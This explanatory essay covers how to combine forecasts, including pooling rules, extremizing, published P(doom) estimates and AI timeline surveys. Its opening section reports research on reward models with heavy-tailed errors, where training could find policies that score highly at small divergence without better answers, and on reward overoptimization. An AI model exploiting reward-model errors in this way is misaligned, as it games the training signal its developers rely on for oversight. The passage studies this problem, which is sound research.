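3. The tail of $V$ is lighter than the tail of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Precisely, $t^p \Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to 0 for some $p>1$.

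Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid V+X \ge t] = E[V].$$

Answers with extremely high scores are no better on average than answers chosen at random. The column for a normal prior and Cauchy error shows the same effect, as the posterior mean falls back to 0 when the estimate rises. If $X$ instead has a sufficiently light tail and $V$ has no upper limit, the average of $V$ grows without limit as the threshold rises.

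In practice, developers usually limit training with a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the original's. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. It does so by producing answers with scores above $t$ with probability $c/t$, which adds about $c$ to the average. The divergence is roughly

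$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

With $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the divergence is only 0.02 if $\Pr(U>t) = t^{-3}$, but about 10 if the tail is exponential, $e^{-t}$. This theorem doesn't require independence, but it shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds, and Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence are more likely to both keep growing.

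The reassuring result for light tails does need independence, which they say probably fails in practice. They give an example in which $V$ is a standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 if $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Every tail is light and the error averages zero for each $V$, yet extreme selection no longer finds excellent answers, because only mediocre ones can have large errors. (They give the limiting average of $V$ as 0. It should be 1, since the selection favours the top of that range, but either way it stops growing.)

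They then tested two small open reward models on 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 16,000 sequences that a chatbot had written. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so it was nothing like the low-divergence exploit in the theorem.

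This is moderate evidence that those two models had light-tailed errors. The search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and the tests measured scores, so the tail of the error has to be inferred. Even if the errors are light-tailed, pushing a reward model too hard could still lower the true quality of answers. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that this happened with small reward models, which it shouldn't if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

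Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed problem by capping the score. But when true value is also heavy-tailed, as with a trading system's profits, a cap removes any incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

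## Combining several people's probabilities for one event

Another person's probability is also evidence, so in principle a forecaster could use Bayes' rule to update on it. She would need to judge how likely the person was to give that number if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, and how far everyone's information overlaps. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, point out that people often have no such judgments. They usually use a simple formula instead.

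The *arithmetic mean* adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The *median* is the middle probability, or halfway between the middle two. The *geometric mean of odds*, which Froolow used for his 1.6%, averages the log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

*Extremizing* moves a pooled probability further from a baseline, which is often 50%. The table omits it because it also requires choosing the baseline and the size of the move.

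| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 1%, 1% and 60% | 21% | 1% | 5.1% |

In the last row, the person who says 60% accounts for nearly all of the mean, but the median would still be 1% if that person had said 2% or 99%.

### The case for averaging log odds

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on AI forecasting, argued in 2021 that the geometric mean of odds should be the default. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, while an insider with private information gives it 0.1%. If the insider had instead said 0.01%, presumably because of much stronger evidence, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

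Sevilla's theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether you pool the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence, provided the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity*. Suppose two experts say 1% and 10%, and then everyone sees evidence that they agree is ten times as probable if the event will happen as if it won't. The geometric mean of odds gives 25% in either order, whereas the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 37% if you pool first and 31% if you update first.

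This objection to the arithmetic mean is weaker than it looks. Someone who averages probabilities on the assumption that one of the two experts is right should also update her weights on the experts. The expert who said 10% had given the new evidence a higher probability than the other expert had, so that expert's weight rises from 50% to 64%. The weighted mean of the updated forecasts is then 37%, the same as if she had pooled first and then updated.

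*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a third argument. A client pays a forecaster by the logarithmic score, $\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability she gave to what actually happened. The forecaster knows nothing about the subject, so she hires two experts and pays each of them half of what their own forecast would score. If they say 1% and 10% and she reports the geometric mean of odds, her profit is 0.025 whether or not the event happens. If she reports the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, her profit is 0.55 if the event happens but only 0.001 if it doesn't. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the geometric mean of odds gives the largest guaranteed profit.

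They also prove that the arithmetic mean gives the best guarantee if the client uses the quadratic or *Brier* score, which depends on the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. So the theorem favours log odds only for people who already prefer the logarithmic score, under which 0.1% and 1% are very different forecasts, though they are nearly the same under the Brier score.

### How the rules have performed

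The best-known test, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), used forecasts from over 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version did best. An older experiment, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the two means. Its forecasts all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two means usually give similar answers.

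Sevilla later scored several rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Lower is better for both scores (the logarithmic score has its sign reversed here). The weighted versions count recently updated forecasts more heavily.

| Rule | Brier, weighted | Logarithmic, weighted | Brier, unweighted | Logarithmic, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.439 |
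| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 | 0.134 | 0.418 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Same, extremized from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 | 0.126 | 0.393 |
| Same, extremized from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 | 0.120 | 0.377 |

The geometric mean of odds beats the arithmetic mean in every column, but weighting by recency helps more than the choice between the two means. The 36% in the last row is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance.

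This is good evidence for questions like those on Metaculus. It is weak evidence about very small probabilities, because the forecasts in the data ranged only from 1% to 99%. The test therefore couldn't show what happens when someone who forecasts one in a million is wrong.

Recent tests on language models don't clearly favor either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took forecasts from 70 models on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and formed 1,121 pairs that left out the best model in each comparison group. The arithmetic mean did at least as well as both models for 66% of pairs, and the geometric mean of odds did so for 61%. But the geometric mean of odds came within 5% of the best model's Brier score slightly more often, for 375 pairs against 345. Learning weights from the data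 made a much bigger difference than the choice between these means. With weights learned from a random half of the questions, a weighted sum of probabilities matched or beat the best model on the other half for 315 pairs, compared with 70 for the plain mean.

The other recent results are also close. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), ten forecasts per question gave a Brier score of 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that averaging log odds doesn't consistently beat averaging probabilities over repeated runs of a model. Where it did help, part of the reason was that the system recorded a failed run as 50%. If the other four runs gave 95%, one failure lowered the arithmetic mean by 9 percentage points and the log-odds mean by only 4. Several runs of one model, or several models with similar training, probably share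 more of their errors than a group of people would, so these tests are weaker evidence about panels of experts.

### The case for averaging probabilities

Alex Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objects that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts each favour a different one:

| | A | B | C |
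| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The last row adds up to only 97.4%. Commenters answered that we can rescale the three numbers to total 100%. Mennen replied that the probability of A then depends on which questions we ask. It is 32.5% if we ask only about A and 33.3% if we also ask about B and C, although the experts' beliefs are the same. The same problem arises if a group pools its probabilities for several routes to an AI catastrophe and adds them up, because the total may differ from the result of pooling everyone's overall P(doom).

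Mennen's argument for the arithmetic mean is that it is exactly right when one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and we can't tell which expert is which. The mean is then an ordinary mixture. One commenter offered a counterexample in which nine people say the chance of winning a lottery is one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in 10, so the mean is a ridiculous 1%. Another commenter kept the ten numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, but the tenth is right, having looked it up and found that it occurs in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can give a sensible answer in both cases.

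Toby Ord objects that Sevilla's default, the geometric mean of odds, can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. One expert puts $p$ at 10% and a second puts it at 0.1%. Under the arithmetic mean, the gamble is worth $0.0505 \times 500 \approx 25$, so we should take it. Under the geometric mean of odds, it is worth about 5, so we should refuse it. If the second expert instead puts $p$ at one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds implies that we should refuse the gamble even for a prize of 500,000, although the first expert still gives it a 10% chance of paying out. Ord finds this crazy, and anyone who thinks either expert could be right should agree with him.

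Another commenter doubted that competent forecasters would ever disagree so much unless one of them had practically seen the answer. Ord replied that scientists often calculate a probability of one in a trillion from a model and report it as their own, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. A careful forecaster may have a lot of evidence for an extreme probability, but one taken from a model often lacks that support.

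Ord's other example shows that the arithmetic mean isn't always the right summary either. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, and we want to know how long it will last on average.

| Method | Implied annual chance | Expected life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the probabilities | 5.05% | 19.8 years |
| Average the log odds | about 1% | about 100 years |
| Calculate each expert's expected life, then average | 0.198% | 505 years |

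Ord prefers 505 years, which is correct if one of the experts is right and the annual chance never changes. The chance of failure in the first year is still 5.05%. After that, each year of survival makes the optimistic expert more likely to be right, as with the wide beta distributions earlier, so no single annual probability is right for every year.

### Where Sevilla and Ord ended up

Sevilla accepted that the arithmetic mean is right for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, like the scenarios in a timeline mixture. For experts who have each weighed all the arguments, he still leaned towards the geometric mean of odds, though with less confidence than before. Ord thought the ideal method would calculate from the whole spread of estimates. Sevilla thought a single best guess was enough for a decision about the event itself, and that the spread mattered when people could still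 learn more. They agreed that the evidence so far didn't settle when each rule works better.

Even for all-things-considered views, the right rule depends on why people disagree. One commenter on Mennen's essay simulated well-calibrated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different, unknown times. Averaging log odds did better, because the more extreme forecasts tend to come from people who have seen more of the news. But suppose two engineers test separate sets of 100 machines, and one sees 1 failure while the other sees 10. They report about 1% and 10%. Together they have seen 11 failures in 200 machines, or 5.5%, which is the arithmetic mean of their reports. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that averaging predictions comes close to combining the data when the samples are large and equal in size.

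Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out which rule is exactly right in several such situations and simulated the loss from using a different one, measured in bits per question. A gambler who loses 0.089 bits per bet relative to someone who knows the correct probability has about 54% as much money as that person after ten bets.

| Situation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying the odds |
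| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of two rival readings is right, equally likely | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Two people have independent evidence, from a 50% prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| As above, but both double their log odds through overconfidence | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Averaged over many pairs of forecasts, the two means lose almost the same amount in the first row. But for forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds loses 0.058 bits in that situation, nearly thirty times that average. Tammet and colleagues show that for two forecasts, all three rules give more than 50% exactly when the forecasts add up to more than 100%. Someone who only wants to know whether an event is more likely than not can therefore use any of them. The choice of rule matters for precautions worth taking at 2% but not at 0.5%.

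### Extremizing and its baseline

In the second row of that table, both means are too cautious. In an example from Mennen, two experts start from a prior of 50%, gather independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, so together they have 9 to 1 against, and the correct probability is 10%, but any average of their probabilities is 25%. If their prior was 10%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour of the event, and the correct probability is 50%.

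Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average log odds, $\bar\ell$, away from the log odds of the prior, $\ell_0$:

$$\ell = \ell_0 + d\,(\bar\ell - \ell_0).$$

The right factor $d$ is $n$ if the $n$ experts have completely independent evidence, and 1 if they all have the same evidence and interpret it correctly. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) likewise attributes the success of extremizing to differences in what forecasters know and how they use it. Choosing $d$ is difficult. According to *aggregating forecasts*, a page on LessWrong, the factor with the best Brier score in the data of Satopää and colleagues lay somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921. Someone who picks the factor after seeing the outcomes may only be fitting it to those questions.

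*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a way to choose the factor in advance. It assumes that an adversary knows the forecaster's rule and chooses what each expert knows to make the rule do as badly as possible. The factor with the best guarantee grows with the number of experts and approaches $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Sevilla used this factor in the last two rows of the Metaculus table.

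The guarantee requires the experts' information to have diminishing returns, so that learning what one more expert knows is worth less if we already know what the others know. Ord describes a case that breaks this condition. A, B and C each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and give C a 50% chance of winning. Whoever held the king would have said 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win. Each expert's information is worth little alone but settles the question when combined with the other's. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that a weaker version of the condition isn't enough, because it allows cases in which no rule can guarantee a better result than picking an expert at random.

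Their theorem is also about estimating a quantity with a small squared error, and Sevilla used his own judgment to extend it to log odds. Neyman told him that experience should ultimately decide the factor. He also suspects that it should be smaller when the experts closely agree, because they probably know many of the same things. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses medical tests to illustrate the danger of ignoring such overlap. If one test tends to give a false positive whenever another does, a patient who counts two positive results as independent evidence will be far too worried.

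For rare events, the baseline can matter more than the factor. Suppose a large group's pooled probability of a catastrophe is 5%, and we extremize it by 1.73:

| Baseline | Extremized probability |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 15% |

On Metaculus, the share of questions that resolved "yes" is a reasonable baseline for extremizing. There is no such record for human extinction, and people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about the prior too. Extremizing from 50% means assuming that everyone started with even odds of catastrophe and then found independent evidence against it.

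Errors are also more serious near 0 and 1. In an earlier test on 847 Metaculus questions, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the weighted Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386, because that score heavily penalises confident mistakes. The person who ran the test thought extremizing had helped mainly because Metaculus forecasters used to be underconfident, and that its advantage shrank as they improved.

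A group can measure its underconfidence only on questions that resolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly, and recommends tracking accuracy on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It also reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on some tests in forecasts of AI benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. On a test of mathematics problems, the true result fell far out in the upper tail of their distributions. A correction for underconfidence would have made those forecasts worse, because the distributions were already too narrow.

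### Pooling published figures for P(doom)

Carlsmith published reviews of his report on power-seeking AI, and many of the reviewers gave their own probability of the catastrophe it describes. Seven of those probabilities are 0.00002%, 0.5%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 65% and at least 77%. The second column below omits the lowest figure.

| Rule | All seven | Without the lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 22% | 26% |
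| Median | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 10% |
| Same, extremized from 50% by 1.73 | 0.09% | 2.3% |

The combined probability ranges from about one in five to less than one in a thousand depending on the method, even though the individual estimates are the same. The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on one reviewer, whose estimate lowers it from 10% to 1.7%. The arithmetic mean depends on two others, whose estimates of 65% and 77% account for 90% of it. Carlsmith chose reviewers for their comments and not as a random sample of experts, so inviting one more person with a very high or very low estimate could easily move the mean by several percentage points.

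For a decision that depends on whether the catastrophe happens, the arithmetic mean is easier to justify here. These reviewers had read the same report and still disagreed by a factor of millions, which looks much more like a dispute over which picture of AI is right than a difference in evidence. The mean should still weight each reviewer by how much we trust them, and the 22% figure assumes we trust all seven equally. The extremized figure is the hardest to defend, because reviewers who had read the same arguments didn't have independent evidence.

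Larger surveys show the same pattern, but less strongly. In Froolow's survey, switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds lowered the overall risk estimate from 17.3% to 2.3%. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the mean probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI within 100 years was 14.4%, and the median was 5%. Either figure could truthfully be reported as what AI researchers think, but the median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is the probability you would assign if you thought each respondent was equally likely to be right.

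Those two numbers aren't enough to calculate the geometric mean of odds. Even if an analyst had all the answers, a single 0% would make the mean zero, so they would first have to replace any zeros with a small number. Froolow replaced them with 1%. Using one in a million would have given a lower result, and an analyst can't tell from a survey answer of 0% which of the two the person meant.

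## Combining whole distributions

A group that forecasts a cost or a date has to combine whole distributions. Suppose Ana and Ben estimate how many years a building project will take. Ana's distribution is normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and Ben's is normal with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. These numbers come from *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Three common methods combine such distributions using weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.

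The *linear pool* is a mixture of the individual distributions. It averages their densities, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$, which is the same as averaging their cumulative probabilities at each value.

*Quantile averaging* averages the values that people give for each cumulative probability $u$, $Q(u) = \sum_i w_i Q_i(u)$. The combined median, for instance, is the average of the medians. On a graph of cumulative curves, quantile averaging averages the curves horizontally, whereas the linear pool averages them vertically (Yu, Taylor and Meng, *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*).

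The *logarithmic pool* takes the weighted geometric mean of the densities and rescales it to total 1:

$$f(x) \propto \prod_i f_i(x)^{w_i}.$$

With equal weights, quantile averaging gives a normal whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of Ana's and Ben's. The logarithmic pool also gives a normal here, but it averages their precisions, 16 and 4, so its variance is 1/10 and its mean is $(16\times 1 + 4\times 3)/20 = 1.4$.

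| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% range | Chance of more than 2.5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 0.25 | 0.59 to 1.41 | almost 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 0.5 | 2.18 to 3.82 | 84% |
| Linear pool (two humps) | 2 | 1.08 | 0.68 to 3.64 | 42% |
| Quantile averaging (one hump) | 2 | 0.375 | 1.38 to 2.62 | 9% |
| Logarithmic pool (one hump) | 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.88 to 1.92 | 0.03% |

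If the builder has to pay a large penalty after 2.5 years, the choice of rule changes the expected penalty by a factor of more than a thousand.

Quantile averaging puts 90% of the probability between 1.38 and 2.62 years. Ana gives that range a 6% chance and Ben gives it 22%, so the combined forecast assigns a high probability to an outcome that both of them consider unlikely. The logarithmic pool is pulled towards Ana's forecast because her curve is narrower. That is sensible if she knows more than Ben, but it also gives overconfident forecasters more influence.

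### What happens to disagreement

The variance of the linear pool has two parts, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, explain in a review of the field:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \mu)^2.$$

The first sum is the average of people's variances, which is 0.16 in the example. The second measures how far apart their means are, which is 1, so most of the linear pool's width comes from disagreement. If Ben's mean were 30 instead of 3, the linear pool's standard deviation would rise to 14.5, while those of the other two rules would stay at 0.375 and 0.32.

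Someone who thinks that either Ana or Ben is right, but can't tell which, should use the linear pool, because their disagreement is then real uncertainty about the project. If their errors were independent and as small as they claim, their means would differ by 2 years or more only about once in 3,000 cases. So at least one of them is probably overconfident or has misunderstood the project. Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool don't reflect this evidence.

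But the linear pool can also be too wide. Suppose the total delay on a project is the sum of two independent delays, $A$ and $B$, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ana has observed $A$, so her forecast for the total is normal with mean $A$ and variance 1. Ben has observed $B$ and forecasts a normal with mean $B$ and variance 1. Both are perfectly calibrated. The average of their means, $(A+B)/2$, has an average squared error of 0.5, but the linear pool's variance averages 1.5. The other two rules give a variance of 1, which is also too wide but less so. (The right answer is to add $A$ and $B$, which removes all the uncertainty, but nobody could know that from the two curves alone.)

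More generally, Wang and colleagues report that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts can be poorly calibrated. They also report that if people's distributions are too narrow, as they usually are, the extra width from disagreement can correct for it. The correction fails if everyone is overconfident and agrees, because pooling then adds no width.

### Units, "never" and yearly odds

The result of quantile averaging depends on the scale. If two people's 90% quantiles for a date are 20 and 500 years away, the average is 260 years on a linear scale and 100 years on a log scale. The linear and logarithmic pools give the same answer on either scale, so a group that averages quantiles has to choose a scale, while a group that uses either pool does not.

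Quantile averaging also has trouble with events that may never happen. If Ben gives "never" a 20% chance, his distribution has no finite 90% quantile, so the group's has none either, however certain Ana is that the event will come soon. An equal-weight linear pool averages Ana's 0% chance of "never" and Ben's 20% to get 10%.

Some analysts combine timelines by taking the geometric mean of odds separately for each year. This is the same as the logarithmic pool for a single event, but not for a whole distribution. With Ana's and Ben's distributions, this method gives a median of 1.67 years, compared with 1.4 for the logarithmic pool. Forecasters who say they "averaged log odds" should therefore specify what they averaged.

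### One fat tail and one thin tail

Suppose Ana and Ben now estimate the damage from an accident, in millions of dollars. Ana's distribution is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Ben's is Pareto with a minimum of 10 and a tail index of 2.

| Distribution | Chance of damage above \$1 billion |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | effectively zero |
| Ben | 1 in 10,000 |
| Linear pool | 1 in 20,000 |
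| Quantile averaging | about 1 in 36,000 |
| Logarithmic pool | effectively zero |

If one person's distribution has a fatter tail than the others', the linear pool keeps that tail and multiplies its probability by the person's weight. If that person's mean is infinite, the pool's mean is infinite too.

The logarithmic pool does nearly the opposite. The square root of a normal density still falls faster than any power law, so the pool of Ana's and Ben's distributions has a thin tail. If both tails are power laws, the pool averages their tail indices, so indices of 1 and 3 become 2. If anyone gives a value zero density, the pool does too, whatever everyone else thinks. This is a strong reason not to use the logarithmic pool for catastrophes unless everyone has thought carefully about their tails.

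Fakoor and colleagues show that quantile averaging produces a distribution whose density at any quantile is a harmonic mean of the individual densities at that quantile, and harmonic means tend to be small. They also prove that averaging two distributions this way gives a tail thinner than the fatter of the two, but their proof assumes that the fatter-tailed density is log-concave, which rules out power laws.

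With a power law, the tail survives. Far from the centre, Ana's quantiles are tiny compared with Ben's, so the average is close to $w$ times Ben's quantile, where $w$ is his weight. If his tail index is $\alpha$, the chance of exceeding a large $x$ is then about

$$\left(\frac{m}{x/w}\right)^{\alpha} = w^\alpha\left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The linear pool multiplies Ben's tail by $w$, and quantile averaging multiplies it by about $w^\alpha$. With equal weights and $\alpha = 2$, the factors are 1/2 and 1/4. But if $\alpha$ is below 1, as in the earlier example of accident damage with an index of 0.64, quantile averaging gives *more* weight to extreme damage than the linear pool does.

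### How the rules have performed

The best-known comparison favours quantile averaging. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the quantile average always has the same mean as the probability average (the linear pool) but a lower variance. On economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average performed better both when the linear pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident. The overconfident case is surprising because narrowing such a forecast should normally make it worse. They explain that the quantile average's different shape can still improve the forecast.

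Busetti (2014), in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts*, compared all three rules in simulations and illustrated them with forecasts of Italian GDP. The properties of quantile averaging fell between those of the other two. The rules differed most when the individual forecasts were biased, and quantile averaging then seemed the best choice overall. The choice of weights also mattered. Fakoor and colleagues add that simple forms of quantile averaging have won several forecasting competitions.

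Evidence from expert elicitation supports the opposite conclusion. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) used the seed questions from 49 earlier studies to test whether each combined distribution was statistically accurate.

| Rule | Studies that rejected accuracy at the 5% level | At the 0.1% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 3 | 1 |
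| Linear pool, equal weights | 2 | 1 |

A perfectly accurate rule would fail the 5% test in two or three of the 49 studies by chance, so the linear pools did about as well as possible. Quantile averaging was the most informative of the three, but its distributions were clearly too narrow. Equal weights did as well on this test as performance weighting, which is Cooke's own method. The dependence between seed questions that Calleo studied probably doesn't explain quantile averaging's 28 failures, since the linear pools passed on the same questions.

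The two sets of results are compatible. Economists who forecast growth several times a year get regular feedback and mostly use the same data, so much of their disagreement may be noise. Experts in elicitation studies often face unfamiliar questions, and their ranges are usually too narrow. The studies also measured different things, and a badly calibrated forecast can still get a good overall score if it is narrow and close to the truth. Forecasting transformative AI seems more like answering those unfamiliar questions than forecasting quarterly growth, which favours the linear pool.

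An analyst with a long record of past forecasts can adjust the linear pool. Wang and colleagues describe one method that drops the people with the highest and lowest means when the pool is too wide, or those with means in the middle when it is too narrow. Other methods rescale each person's spread or transform the combined probabilities. But Wang and colleagues also cite case studies in which the more elaborate pools performed about as well as the simple one.

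### From survey answers to one curve

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, show how much these choices affect a widely quoted forecast. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers. Each researcher gave three points on a cumulative curve. To get a single curve for the group, an analyst has to fit a distribution to each person's points and then combine the distributions.

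Half the respondents saw fixed years and gave probabilities, such as the chance that a milestone would be reached within 20 years. The other half saw fixed probabilities and gave years, such as the number of years until the milestone was 50% likely. People who received fixed years consistently gave later forecasts. For example, when researchers in that group estimated the chance that AI could do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, their median answer was 50%. In the other group, about 85% named 2043 or earlier as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

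The survey also defined full automation in two ways. In the *task* version, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the *occupation* version, machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Tasks | Occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
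| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, switching from fixed probabilities to fixed years moves the date of a 50% chance from 20 to 40 years away. The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger, at 69 years. The original analysis put the combined median at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

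Such a gap is hard to justify, because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Only the task version included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation version came after a series of questions about particular jobs. But these differences are unlikely to account for seven decades. Many respondents probably had no settled view and formed one from the question in front of them.

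Adamczewski therefore gives the two versions equal weight in a single forecast. He worries that readers will otherwise pick the number they prefer. Of the first 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two forecasts; six gave only the task result and one gave both. A single figure prevents that choice, but its date depends on the equal weighting and corresponds to neither question. Anyone who uses it should also report the gap between the two forecasts, which is one of the survey's most important findings.

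### Fitting a curve to three points

The original analysis fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers by least squares. A gamma has only two parameters, so it usually can't match all three points.

Fitting by squared error can badly distort probabilities near 0 or 1. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. The squared-error penalty for this is about the same as for changing 50% to 60%. When the gamma couldn't match all three points, it often matched two closely and missed the 10% or 90% point. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

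Adamczewski recommends the logarithmic loss instead, where $p_i$ are the stated probabilities and $\hat p_i$ are the fitted ones:

$$L = -\sum_i \left[p_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\right].$$

Compared with a perfect fit, changing 90% to 99.98% increases this loss about 26 times as much as changing 50% to 60%. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points and other standard families, such as the Weibull.

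None of these changes made much difference to the combined forecast, possibly because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small. His method for constructing the flexible curves is proprietary, so outsiders can't check exactly how it works, but he has published the fitted curves. He also had no obvious motive to find that his own method made little difference.

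### Why zeros break the geometric mean

Combining the individual curves by averaging the years directly gives absurd results, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The median answer for when all occupations would have a 50% chance of being automatable was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years.

The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason. In almost any year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to those values, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%. The zeros cause the same problem as they did for P(doom), a single 100% makes the pooled probability 1, and having both leaves it undefined. The rounding also adds a bias. Ordinary software can store a probability of $10^{-18}$ but rounds $1-10^{-18}$ to exactly 1, so a very confident "yes" becomes certain before an equally confident "no" does.

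Replacing extreme probabilities with fixed limits, as Froolow did, again makes the result depend heavily on the limits chosen. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the arithmetic mean of the original probabilities. Adamczewski considers these limits extreme because the survey asked for the dates of a 10% and a 90% chance.

### Mean against median

The remaining practical choices for each year were the arithmetic mean of the probabilities (the linear pool) and their median. The original analysis used the mean. Adamczewski chose the median, which changed the combined forecast far more than any change of distribution family did.

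A small example shows why. Suppose five people give these chances that a milestone will be reached by an early year and by a late year:

| | Five answers | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early year | 0%, 0%, 5%, 60%, 100% | 33% | 5% |
| Late year | 20%, 70%, 98%, 100%, 100% | 78% | 98% |

The mean reflects the minority who expect early success and, at later dates, the minority who still have doubts. The median leaves out both, so it rises from low to high over a shorter period. In all six survey questions Adamczewski plotted, the median started below the mean and later overtook it.

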